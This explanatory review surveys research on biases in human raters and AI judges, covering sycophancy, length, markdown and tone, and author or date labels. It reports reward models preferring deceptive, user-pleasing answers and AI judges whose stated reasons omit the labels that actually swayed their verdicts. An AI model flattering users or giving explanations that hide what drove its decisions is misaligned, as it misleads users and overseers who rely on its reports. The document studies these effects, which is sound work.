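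The researchers found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human ratings makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. But the two companies' models also differ in many other ways.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

A model can also please a rater by agreeing with a user's mistake, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how people and a reward model judge such answers. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Anthropic's Claude 2 was to call them true. One of the easiest was that climate change is a hoax, and one of the hardest was that the sun looks yellow from space.

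For each misconception, a model wrote a paragraph refuting it and a deliberately deceptive paragraph supporting it. The researchers generated 4,096 versions of the deceptive paragraph and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They also wrote bare corrections, such as "I don't think that's right."

The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the deceptive paragraph to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a full refutation to the deceptive paragraph, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the deceptive paragraph 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers also compared each deceptive paragraph with the full refutation and were not allowed to look anything up. They mostly preferred the refutation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

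The 95% figure is weak evidence that the reward model ignores arguments. The deceptive paragraph is full of arguments and the bare correction has none, so a judge that weighed arguments but couldn't check facts might well prefer the deceptive paragraph too. The comparison with full refutations is fairer, although the researchers had selected the best of thousands of deceptive paragraphs and had not done the same for the refutations. The crowdworkers weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so the answers weren't flattering them. Their mistakes show how hard it is to tell a good false argument from a true one without outside knowledge.

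Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers about each misconception, all written by a model prompted to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were still sycophantic. About 25% of these misconceptions had no truthful answer to choose from, so even a perfect judge would have picked a sycophantic one. For about half of the hardest misconceptions, then, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

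The researchers also looked for a preference for agreement in existing training data. They used GPT-4 to label 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer was chosen. But being truthful also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

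Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

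The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favored the less agreeable answer. How much raters reward misplaced agreement therefore depends on who they are, what they are rating and the instructions they are given, so a reward model trained on human ratings need not learn to favor agreement.

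### Conditions that might help raters

Asking people to score separate criteria changes their overall verdict. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from raters who had gone through the list of errors and from raters who never saw it. For almost every kind of error, overall scores were more closely related to the errors reported when the raters had used the list. Some of this difference may come from raters staying consistent with their own answers, because the same people supplied both the errors and the scores. Using the list seems to make people give more weight to the errors they notice, but raters who used it still missed most factual errors, even though they were asked about them directly.

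No experiment seems to have compared raters who must explain their choices with raters who need not. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better answer and wrote down why. All of them had to explain their choices, so the effect of explaining on their judgment is unknown. The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped in training a judge. A model that learned to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known better answers, while the same kind of model trained on the verdicts alone scored 90.0%.

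The effect of expertise is difficult to isolate. In the study of tone, the researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors as crowdworkers did in answers written without a special instruction. But the researchers had no special knowledge of most of the topics, and probably differed from the crowdworkers more in care and patience. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three expert annotators made 500 comparisons between stories by two models and showed no significant preference for longer or shorter stories (z = −1.01, where a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would be significant). No group of ordinary readers rated the same stories, so this doesn't show that expertise was the reason.

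Time may explain part of the difference between crowdworkers and researchers. Hosking and colleagues paid 60 pence for each pair of answers that a rater checked for errors, and the median rater earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes to read two answers, look up their claims and answer fourteen yes-or-no questions. The study didn't randomly assign some raters more time, so it didn't test whether time affected their ratings.

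Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, compared a slower way of rating with a faster one, although they did not set out to study time. They took 100 prompts with two answers each and randomly assigned people to read the answers or hear a synthetic voice speak them. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. After exclusions, 94 people rated the answers on a slider from 1 to 100.

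Longer answers got higher ratings in both groups, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers than for listeners (4.92 against 3.52), a difference that was only just significant (p = .045). The researchers think this is probably because listeners couldn't skim or see at a glance how long an answer was. Listeners also spent more time on each trial (136 seconds against 79), which might have made them less sensitive to length. In a smaller follow-up, where people also heard the preceding conversation, the effect of length was close to zero.

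There was no independent measure of which answers were better, so less sensitivity to length may not mean better judgment. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, hardly more than chance. In their written comments, readers mentioned "detail" more often, while listeners more often mentioned "user" and "help". If the longer answers were more thorough, the listeners may have missed something that the readers noticed.

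### Evidence and critiques

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how well people judge accuracy when they can look up sources. Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers to judge whether 1,918 sentences from its Gemini chatbot were accurate, and let them search the web. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes were right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

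The researchers therefore gave those 280 sentences to people and left the rest to the AI, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They then tried ten forms of AI help for the raters. Showing the raters only search results and relevant quotations brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. People rated only about one sentence in seven, so a two-point overall gain means their accuracy on those sentences rose by about 14 points.

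All of these raters could already search for themselves, so the improvement came from having someone else find the relevant passages. This fits the tone experiment, in which raters had instructions to use Google and still missed most factual errors. Raters who check for themselves have to decide which claims are doubtful and where to look. When a quotation appears next to the sentence, they only have to compare the two. The Nijmegen students could similarly recognize the stronger argument when they saw it beside its weaker counterpart.

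Helping raters with a critique is riskier. When Jain and colleagues also showed the AI's explanation, verdict or confidence, raters relied on the AI too much, following it even when it was wrong. An explanation is itself a persuasive message, and a rater who couldn't judge the original sentence may be no better at judging the explanation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports a related result. On one set of everyday questions, reading a GPT-4o argument against an answer lowered people's average rating of the answer's plausibility in 69% of cases, while reading an argument for it raised the average rating in 28%.

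Critiques can still be useful where the critic knows more than the rater. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to find faults in other models' work. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

As the raters in the Google DeepMind study gained practice, seeing evidence such as search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that included the AI's opinion made them less accurate. Help that works for new raters may therefore need to be tested again on experienced ones.

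### Raters who disagree with themselves

All of this assumes that raters have a judgment that tone or evidence can influence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings are made up on the spot. Some raters have no opinion but give one because the form requires it. Others form one from whatever they happen to notice, which would be different on another day. One rater in their data saw the same exchange three times, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's friendly greeting, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

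Random ratings of this kind tend to cancel out when averaged, unlike the bias from a cue that sways all raters the same way. Suppose an answer deserves 60 points, a confident tone adds 5 to everyone's rating, and individual ratings also vary at random with a standard deviation of 20. The average of nine raters will typically land within about 7 points of 65, and the average of a hundred within 2 points. Adding raters brings the average closer to 65, not to 60. A reward model trained on enough of these ratings would learn to favor the confident tone.

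Two pairs of prompts in the paper illustrate the difference. Raters scored how harmful it would be to answer each prompt, and the researchers considered the prompts in each pair equivalent. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in a commercial app. The two scores differed by more than 30 points for 22% of raters, but the averages were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. The other pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share of raters, 24%, gave the two versions very different scores, but here the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. If the reactor prompts really were equivalent, their wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, as a cue would.

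Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when developers leave out inconsistent raters. They measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Then they simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. Drawing the panels only from the more consistent half of raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency was not just random error around a shared opinion.

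The flipped labels may not be better. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who recognizes this will give varied scores and may count as inconsistent. The researchers also didn't report how many labels would flip if they dropped half the raters at random. Panels from the less consistent half flipped labels on 11 prompts, compared with 17 for panels from the consistent half. With only five raters to a panel, some of these changes are probably due to chance. The paper doesn't establish whether removing inconsistent raters leads to a better reward model.

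Removing inconsistent ratings would also do little to reduce the influence of surface cues, because someone who always mistakes confidence for accuracy rates consistently. Agreement between raters doesn't rule out such a bias either. Broukhim and colleagues found that averaging the ratings of about nine readers raised reliability from 0.24 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but those readers still favored longer answers. The crowdworkers in the tone study mostly agreed with one another about factual errors, but only a separate fact check revealed how many they had missed.

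## The same answer in markdown and in plain prose

Chatbots often format their answers in markdown, which uses hash signs for headings, asterisks for bold text and hyphens for bullet points. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether LLM judges prefer an answer in markdown to the same answer in plain prose. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. Soumik ran them between April and June 2025, so the results describe models that are now several generations old.

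### Fifty pairs with the same content

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test material, 50 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and instruction following. Each pair gave the same content once in markdown and once in prose. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could choose either answer or declare a tie. Since the content was the same, Soumik counted a tie as the right verdict and any overall preference as bias:

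b = (share of verdicts for markdown) − (share of verdicts for prose)

The score is the share of comparisons in which a judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose, so it runs from −1 to 1. Ties count toward neither share. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, the same as a judge that never declared a tie and chose markdown 88% of the time (0.88 − 0.12). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored +0.72, Claude +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

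Soumik measured the effect of order with pairs of identical answers, and no judge favored either position by more than 0.04. This test is easy because a tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers.

GPT-4o's average score for markdown was low because it favored markdown for factual questions (+0.40) but prose for creative writing (−0.45), though each of these figures comes from only 20 verdicts. Claude scored +1.00 for both mathematics and factual questions and 0 for creative writing. Soumik's basic prompt didn't specify what makes an answer better, so a judge might reasonably prefer headings and lists where they make a technical answer easier to follow.

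To see whether people share this preference, Soumik and a volunteer each went through 30 of the pairs and picked the answer they would rather read and use. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, Llama 73%, Claude 83%, Gemini Flash 90% and Gemini Pro 97%.

Two people are a very small sample, and one of them had designed the study. One chose markdown for 63% of the pairs and the other for 50%, and they agreed on 53%, barely more than chance. Soumik excluded a third annotator who had picked the first answer every time. Soumik estimates a margin of error of 13 points for the 57%, so Llama's 73% is just outside it. Gemini Pro's preference for markdown is much stronger than either annotator's, but a larger group of readers might like markdown more than these two did.

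Style scores also depend on the texts in the test, so scores from different test sets aren't directly comparable. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which judges compared a factual answer with the same answer with a bullet in front of it. How often they chose the bulleted version depended on the answer's length.

### Padded answers and truncated ones

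Soumik measured the effect of length with two other sets of pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a longer version of the other with no new facts. The longer versions averaged 178 words and the originals 64. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete, averaging 485 words, and the other was the same text cut off after about 40% of its length.

The table shows the judges' preferences with the basic prompt and their accuracy on 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a test set in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

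| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter (padding) | Complete over truncated | Correct on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% | 73.4% |

The padding scores are based on which answer was actually longer, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. According to one summary in the paper, all five judges preferred shorter answers. That conflicts with these scores and is probably left over from an earlier calculation that used the answers' positions.

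The two Gemini models and Llama favored padding, so length affected their choices. They also preferred complete answers, but a judge that simply liked long answers would do the same. The longer answer was about 2.7 times as long as the shorter one in both sets, yet Gemini Pro chose it every time when it was more complete and only about 70% of the time (assuming no ties) when it was padded. This difference suggests that content also affected Gemini Pro's choices, unless it was responding to the number of extra words, which was larger for the complete answers.

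There is clearer evidence that Claude responds to substance. It slightly preferred the shorter answer when the longer one only added padding, and always chose the longer one when it added content. But it also strongly preferred markdown, so a judge can resist padding and still be swayed by formatting.

The LLMBar results show that a judge can respond strongly to a surface cue and still respond to substance. Gemini Pro had the strongest preference for markdown and was also the most accurate of the five judges when one answer was better. GPT-4o had the weakest preference for markdown and ranked fourth in accuracy. But LLMBar's misleading answers rely on various kinds of superficial appeal, so these results don't show how often markdown would make each judge choose a worse answer.

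### When the plain answer is the better one

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 500 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. They added typeset equations, step headers and labels to the wrong solution in each pair and left the correct one in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Google's small Gemma 4 model 91.2%. The judges might have made some of the remaining errors even without the added formatting. In a similar test with verbose wrong answers, Claude and gpt-oss-120b were right about 95% of the time, but Gemma only 76.4%.

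Formatting had a larger effect in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used general chatbot answers that people had compared. The researchers had a language model remove attractive formatting from the better answer and add it to the worse one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reversed 22% of its previously correct verdicts, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 18% and OpenAI's o4-mini 14%. Lengthening the worse answer reversed 11%, 23% and 31% respectively. The formatting change also reversed between 20% and 50% of correct verdicts by seven reward models.

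These percentages probably overstate the effect of the cues, because they count only correct verdicts that became wrong. Across all twelve kinds of cue in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones, but also 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Many of the reversals may therefore be random changes on close comparisons.

The difference between the two studies makes sense if formatting matters most where quality is hard to judge. A judge can check a mathematics answer by solving the problem itself, but one piece of advice may be only slightly better than another. However, Zhou and colleagues also tested older models than Yin and colleagues did, so the type of question may not be the main reason.

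### Remedies and what they changed

Soumik tested several ways to improve the judges, using 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a public set of chatbot answers with human preferences. One prompt contained a rubric with five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, each scored from 1 to 5. Another required step-by-step analysis before the verdict. A third method presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The combined method put the rubric and the step-by-step analysis in one prompt and also presented each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human one.

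| Judge | Basic prompt | Rubric | Step by step | Both orders | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |

The combined method clearly helped Claude and Gemini Flash, and those gains remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The rubric alone didn't reliably help any judge, and no method made much difference to Gemini Pro or GPT-4o.

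Some of the gains may come from better use of ties. People called 24% of the pairs ties, but with the basic prompt every judge except Claude did so for only 3% or 4%. Presenting pairs in both orders produced more ties, which brought the judges closer to the human pattern. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, presenting both orders lowered the accuracy of all five judges by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%. It also cut Claude's ties on MT-Bench from 24% to 4%, so part of the accuracy gain may also come from declaring fewer ties.

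A judge can agree with people more often and still favor markdown. Soumik tested this by repeating the style test with each method. Step-by-step analysis reduced the preference most, from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. The combined method made little difference, leaving Gemini Pro at +0.74 and Claude at +0.73, even though Claude agreed with people much more often under it. The people who rated the MT-Bench answers may like formatting too, in which case a judge that ignored it could agree with them less.

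Step-by-step analysis also made some judges more favorable to padding. GPT-4o's preference for longer answers went from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Switching one verdict from the shorter answer to the longer one moves this score by 0.04, so Claude's change amounts to only four or five verdicts. Soumik suggests that a more detailed analysis may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. That would resemble Chaiken and Maheswaran's answering-machine experiment, where the source of an ambiguous description influenced what careful readers thought about it.

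### Research ideas in fifteen versions

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several aspects of style other than formatting and length, using 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. A language model rewrote each idea in up to fifteen versions. Some changed only the style, such as by making the idea sound visionary, overconfident or especially novel. Others added substance, removed it or introduced a logical flaw, and a few combined weak substance with persuasive language. Judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity.

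The researchers used three measures:

- The style bias index is the average size of the difference between the scores of a restyled idea and a neutral paraphrase. The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but this cancels out.
- The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance got the higher score.
- The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a strong idea in plain language outscored a weak one in persuasive language.

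Four general-purpose judges, tested with and without background literature, had an average style bias index of 0.566, a substance recognition rate of 50% and an adversarial win rate of 55%. Equal scores count as failures in both rates.

These averages depend heavily on one weak judge, the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the two rates rise to 62% and 70%. The study's title also overstates its results. If persuasive language swayed judges more than substance did, they should do worse when the weak version has it, but the adversarial win rate is higher than the substance recognition rate. This comparison is rough because the two rates use different pairs.

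The style bias index ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation in a judge's scores raises it just as a consistent preference would. Clarity scores changed most, by 1.185 points on average, but restyling a text can make it more or less clear. The change of 0.702 points in feasibility is harder to justify, though the rewriting may have altered some ideas. Annotators who checked a sample thought that about one pair in ten differed in scientific quality.

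A low index isn't necessarily a good sign, either. Without background literature, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had an index of 0.308 and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B had 0.780, but the smaller model recognized better substance in 86% of pairs and the larger one in only 51%. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of just 0.078 when it received literature from the idea's field, but both its rates were zero because it gave almost every version the same score.

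Giving a judge more information sometimes reduced the influence of both style and substance. When DeepSeek-V3.2 also received the titles and abstracts of 50 relevant papers, its style bias index fell from 0.487 to 0.202, but its substance recognition rate also fell, from 76% to 40%. The abstracts may have distracted it from the idea it was judging.

Ji and colleagues then trained a separate model to identify the style of each text and prompt the judge not to reward it. This raised the substance recognition rate to 76% and the adversarial win rate to 90%, averaged over the four judges, while the style bias index fell only slightly, to 0.501. In the scoring rule r = a × quality + b × cue, this looks more like an increase in a than a decrease in b. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 examples, and it may not work as well on styles missing from them.

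Even modest style effects can change the result when a judge picks a few ideas from many. Restyling the ideas changed 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty.

### Judges released in 2026

No published study seems to compare markdown and prose for judges released in the second half of 2026, but newer tests cover length and tone. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that 21 judges showed almost no preference for longer answers on MT-Bench. The study used only one rubric and one way of measuring length, and the paper warns that the result may not hold for other tasks.

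*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judges compared pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, where one answer was clearer and more coherent than the other. They chose the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time, but only 75% to 87% of the time when the researchers padded it with redundant sentences. Padding the other answer made almost no difference.

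The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favored padded answers. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded and fell to 72% when the worse one was. Lukassen and colleagues classify the newer judges' tendency to favor unpadded answers as a bias too, because the prompt told them to ignore length. But redundant sentences make an answer less clear, and clarity was one of the few differences between the answers, so some of these changed verdicts may be justified.

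The order of the answers now matters much less. With the 2026 judges, swapping two different answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. For GPT-4o the figure was 21, even though Soumik had found almost no position effect in that model when the two answers were identical.

Emotional tone had a far larger effect than padding. When the researchers used cheerful, sad, angry or fearful versions of the clearer answer, with the same conclusion, the typical 2026 judge chose it 30% of the time, down from 97%. Some of these verdicts are easy to defend, since one angry version includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" and the judges were instructed to consider helpfulness as well as accuracy. A cheerful tone is harder to object to, but it still changed 44% of the typical judge's verdicts.

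The same judges were also sensitive to bad reasoning. When the better answer kept its correct conclusion but gave nonsensical reasons, they switched to the other answer between 89% and 97% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the nonsense was hard to miss. One solution calculated the price of a magazine using unicorn horns, a much more obvious flaw than those students overlooked in the Nijmegen experiments.

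## Labels about date and source, and the effect of a warning

Rewriting an answer in another style can change its content slightly, so a judge that prefers one version may be responding to that change. Labels avoid this problem because researchers can leave both answers unchanged and only add a sentence about who wrote each one or when. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way in *The Silent Judge*.

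### Invented labels on unchanged answers

The researchers took 100 pairs of answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for judges of creative writing. After each pair they added two invented labels. For example, they dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950. The judge chose the better answer and gave a short reason. Then the researchers swapped the labels and asked again.

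The verdict shift rate measures how much swapping the labels changes the verdicts. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of the judge's reasons that mention the label.

The paper defines the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but the figures it reports are differences between two selection rates, like the one above. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so the labels may have changed more individual verdicts than the figures indicate. Each figure also compares a label that favors the first answer with one that counts against it, so the shift from an unlabeled pair would be roughly half as large.

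Gemini's verdicts shifted 16 points toward newer explanations. For stories, the date shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. Labels about the author also shifted verdicts. When judging explanations, GPT-4o favored an expert over an unknown source by 18 points, but favored a human over an unknown source by only 7 and over a language model by 4. When judging stories, GPT-4o favored the human over the language model by 16 points and Gemini by 22. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts, which could be chance.

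A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the shifts for stories, in points.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
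| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction, perhaps because developers train models to avoid these biases. Averaged over all labels, the shifts were somewhat larger for stories (23 points) than for explanations (18), but five of the six judges responded more to dates when judging explanations. Llama's shift for dates was 37 points for explanations and 14 for stories. A judge that cannot check every fact could reasonably consider an explanation's age, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but the year is much weaker evidence of a story's quality.

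These judges are all old now and differ widely, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current judge would respond to the same labels.

### Reasons that leave out the label

In *The Silent Judge*, neither model mentioned a label in any of its reasons. In the larger study, the rate at which judges mentioned a label was also at or near zero in most cases. The exceptions were Gemma and Qwen on factual questions. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and the author's education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned them in 57% and 76%. For stories, no judge mentioned either label in more than 13% of its reasons.

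A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdicts. On factual questions, Qwen referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. So a developer who reads a judge's reasons to find out which cues influence it will miss most of them and may worry about others that have little effect.

The order of the output limits what these rates show. The prompt required the judge to give its choice before its reason, so the verdict was already fixed when the judge wrote its explanation. A judge that reasons before its verdict might mention a label more often.

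### The same labels shown to people

In the 1981 exam experiment, the Carnegie name mainly swayed students who had no stake in the proposal. But ratings of a proposal and choices between two answers are on different scales, so we can't tell from that result whether people or models give more weight to a source. Haverals and Martin (2025) compared the two directly in *The human-authorship halo* by showing the same texts and labels to 556 people and 13 language models.

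Each pair of texts told the same trivial story about a bus passenger in a particular style, such as Cockney or science fiction. One version came from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, and GPT-4 wrote the other. The evaluators chose the version they thought matched the style better. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
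| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Crediting GPT-4's text to a human instead of an AI made people 13.7 points more likely to choose it and models 34.3 points more likely. Each of the 13 models shifted by more than the human average. The models shifted about as much when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame is not the main explanation.

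One of the styles forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt broke this rule nine times. Models chose this attempt in 11 of 38 runs when it was labelled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was falsely labelled as human. Among people, 12 of 31 chose it with the correct label and 6 of 33 with the false one. The numbers are small, but the false label did not make people more likely to choose a text with a plain defect. Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, so the defect was probably harder for them to find, and Kruglanski and Thompson's point about difficulty applies.

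The models' explanations changed with the labels. GPT-4o mini praised Queneau's science-fiction version as imaginative when it carried his name, and faulted the same text for veering into the absurd when it carried an AI label. This resembles the effect of the Consumer Reports name in the answering-machine experiment. But here too the models explained their choices afterwards, so the explanations don't establish how the label affected the choice.

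Models may respond more strongly because developers train them to use whatever information a prompt contains. A person can dismiss a label as irrelevant, while a model may treat it as a sign of what the user considers important. The study's participants had no stake in the verdict, so the human figure may be higher than it would be for motivated raters.

### A record with missing entries

A judge has nothing to check a label about an author against. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave judges both a short record and the documents that could contradict it. The documents were RFCs, the numbered technical papers that define how the internet works. Newer RFCs sometimes replace older ones, and the publisher keeps an exact index of these replacements.

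The researchers selected 48 cases in which a newer document replaced an older one, and for each they wrote a question asking which document specified some technology on a given date. The faulty answer cited a document that had already been replaced. Judges saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but the researchers had removed any sentence from the abstracts that announced the replacement, so the judges usually had to infer it.

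A judge could catch every faulty answer by objecting to all old documents, so the test also included correct answers that such a judge would wrongly reject. Some cited the same old document, but for a date before its replacement existed. Others cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so it was still in force.

In most versions of the test, judges also received one line from an amendment record that gave the cited document's status. When the record was accurate, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 faults, but a lookup would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". They counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason for objecting. The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught.

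| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it, and this happened again when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements. In most missed cases, the judge approved the answer without comment. The accurate wording "no replacement recorded" did not reliably help the judges catch the replacements they had missed.

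Telling the judges that the record was unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. Claude had only eight to recover, and its improvement was not significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .062).

False alarms also rose again with the warning. With the documents alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of the 48 answers that cited an updated but still valid document. It objected to none with the record and to 8 again with the warning. In the same three conditions, Gemini wrongly objected to 6, 0 and 6 answers, and Claude to 9, 4 and 7.

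The catch rate minus the false-alarm rate roughly measures how much the documents influenced the verdict. For Gemini, this difference was 83 points with the documents alone, 4 with the record and 79 with the warning. For GPT-5.5, it was 79, 38 and 79. Gemini therefore almost stopped distinguishing replaced documents from updated ones when it had the record.

### Motivation or a less trusted source

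The warning contained no information about any particular document, and the judges had both abstracts all along. Three of them could evidently find most of the faults, but did so less often when an apparently official record was available. In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, they had the ability but lacked the motivation. Chaiken's account of when people stop thinking fits even better, because an official record can provide enough confidence with little effort. A warning removes some of that confidence, and only the documents can restore it.

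However, warning a judge that a record is incomplete gives the judge a good reason to rely on it less, whereas telling students that they would have to take the exam did not make the Carnegie Commission any less credible. In the scoring rule r = a × quality + b × cue, the warning may only have lowered b. The results look more like this than like extra effort, because the warned judges did about as well as they had with the documents alone. If they had examined the documents more closely, Claude should have caught more than 17 faults, or the judges should have raised fewer false alarms than before.

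Shah and colleagues take the return of the false alarms as a sign that the judges switched from the record to the documents instead of weighing one against the other. That may be right, but the false alarms are weak evidence for it. The record listed both the replaced documents and the updated ones as "in force", so a judge could not tell from it which entries to trust. A careful person given the same warning would also have relied on the documents and made any mistakes they led to.

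The researchers offer other explanations for the original drop. The judges may have trusted the record because the prompt presented it as a lookup and gave no reason to doubt it, which would be defensible. They may have treated the status line as part of the question, not as evidence to evaluate. Or the line may have stood out because it was short and came just before the instructions. But the unverified note was just as short and in the same place, and with it three judges regained most of their lost catches, so prominence is probably not the whole explanation.

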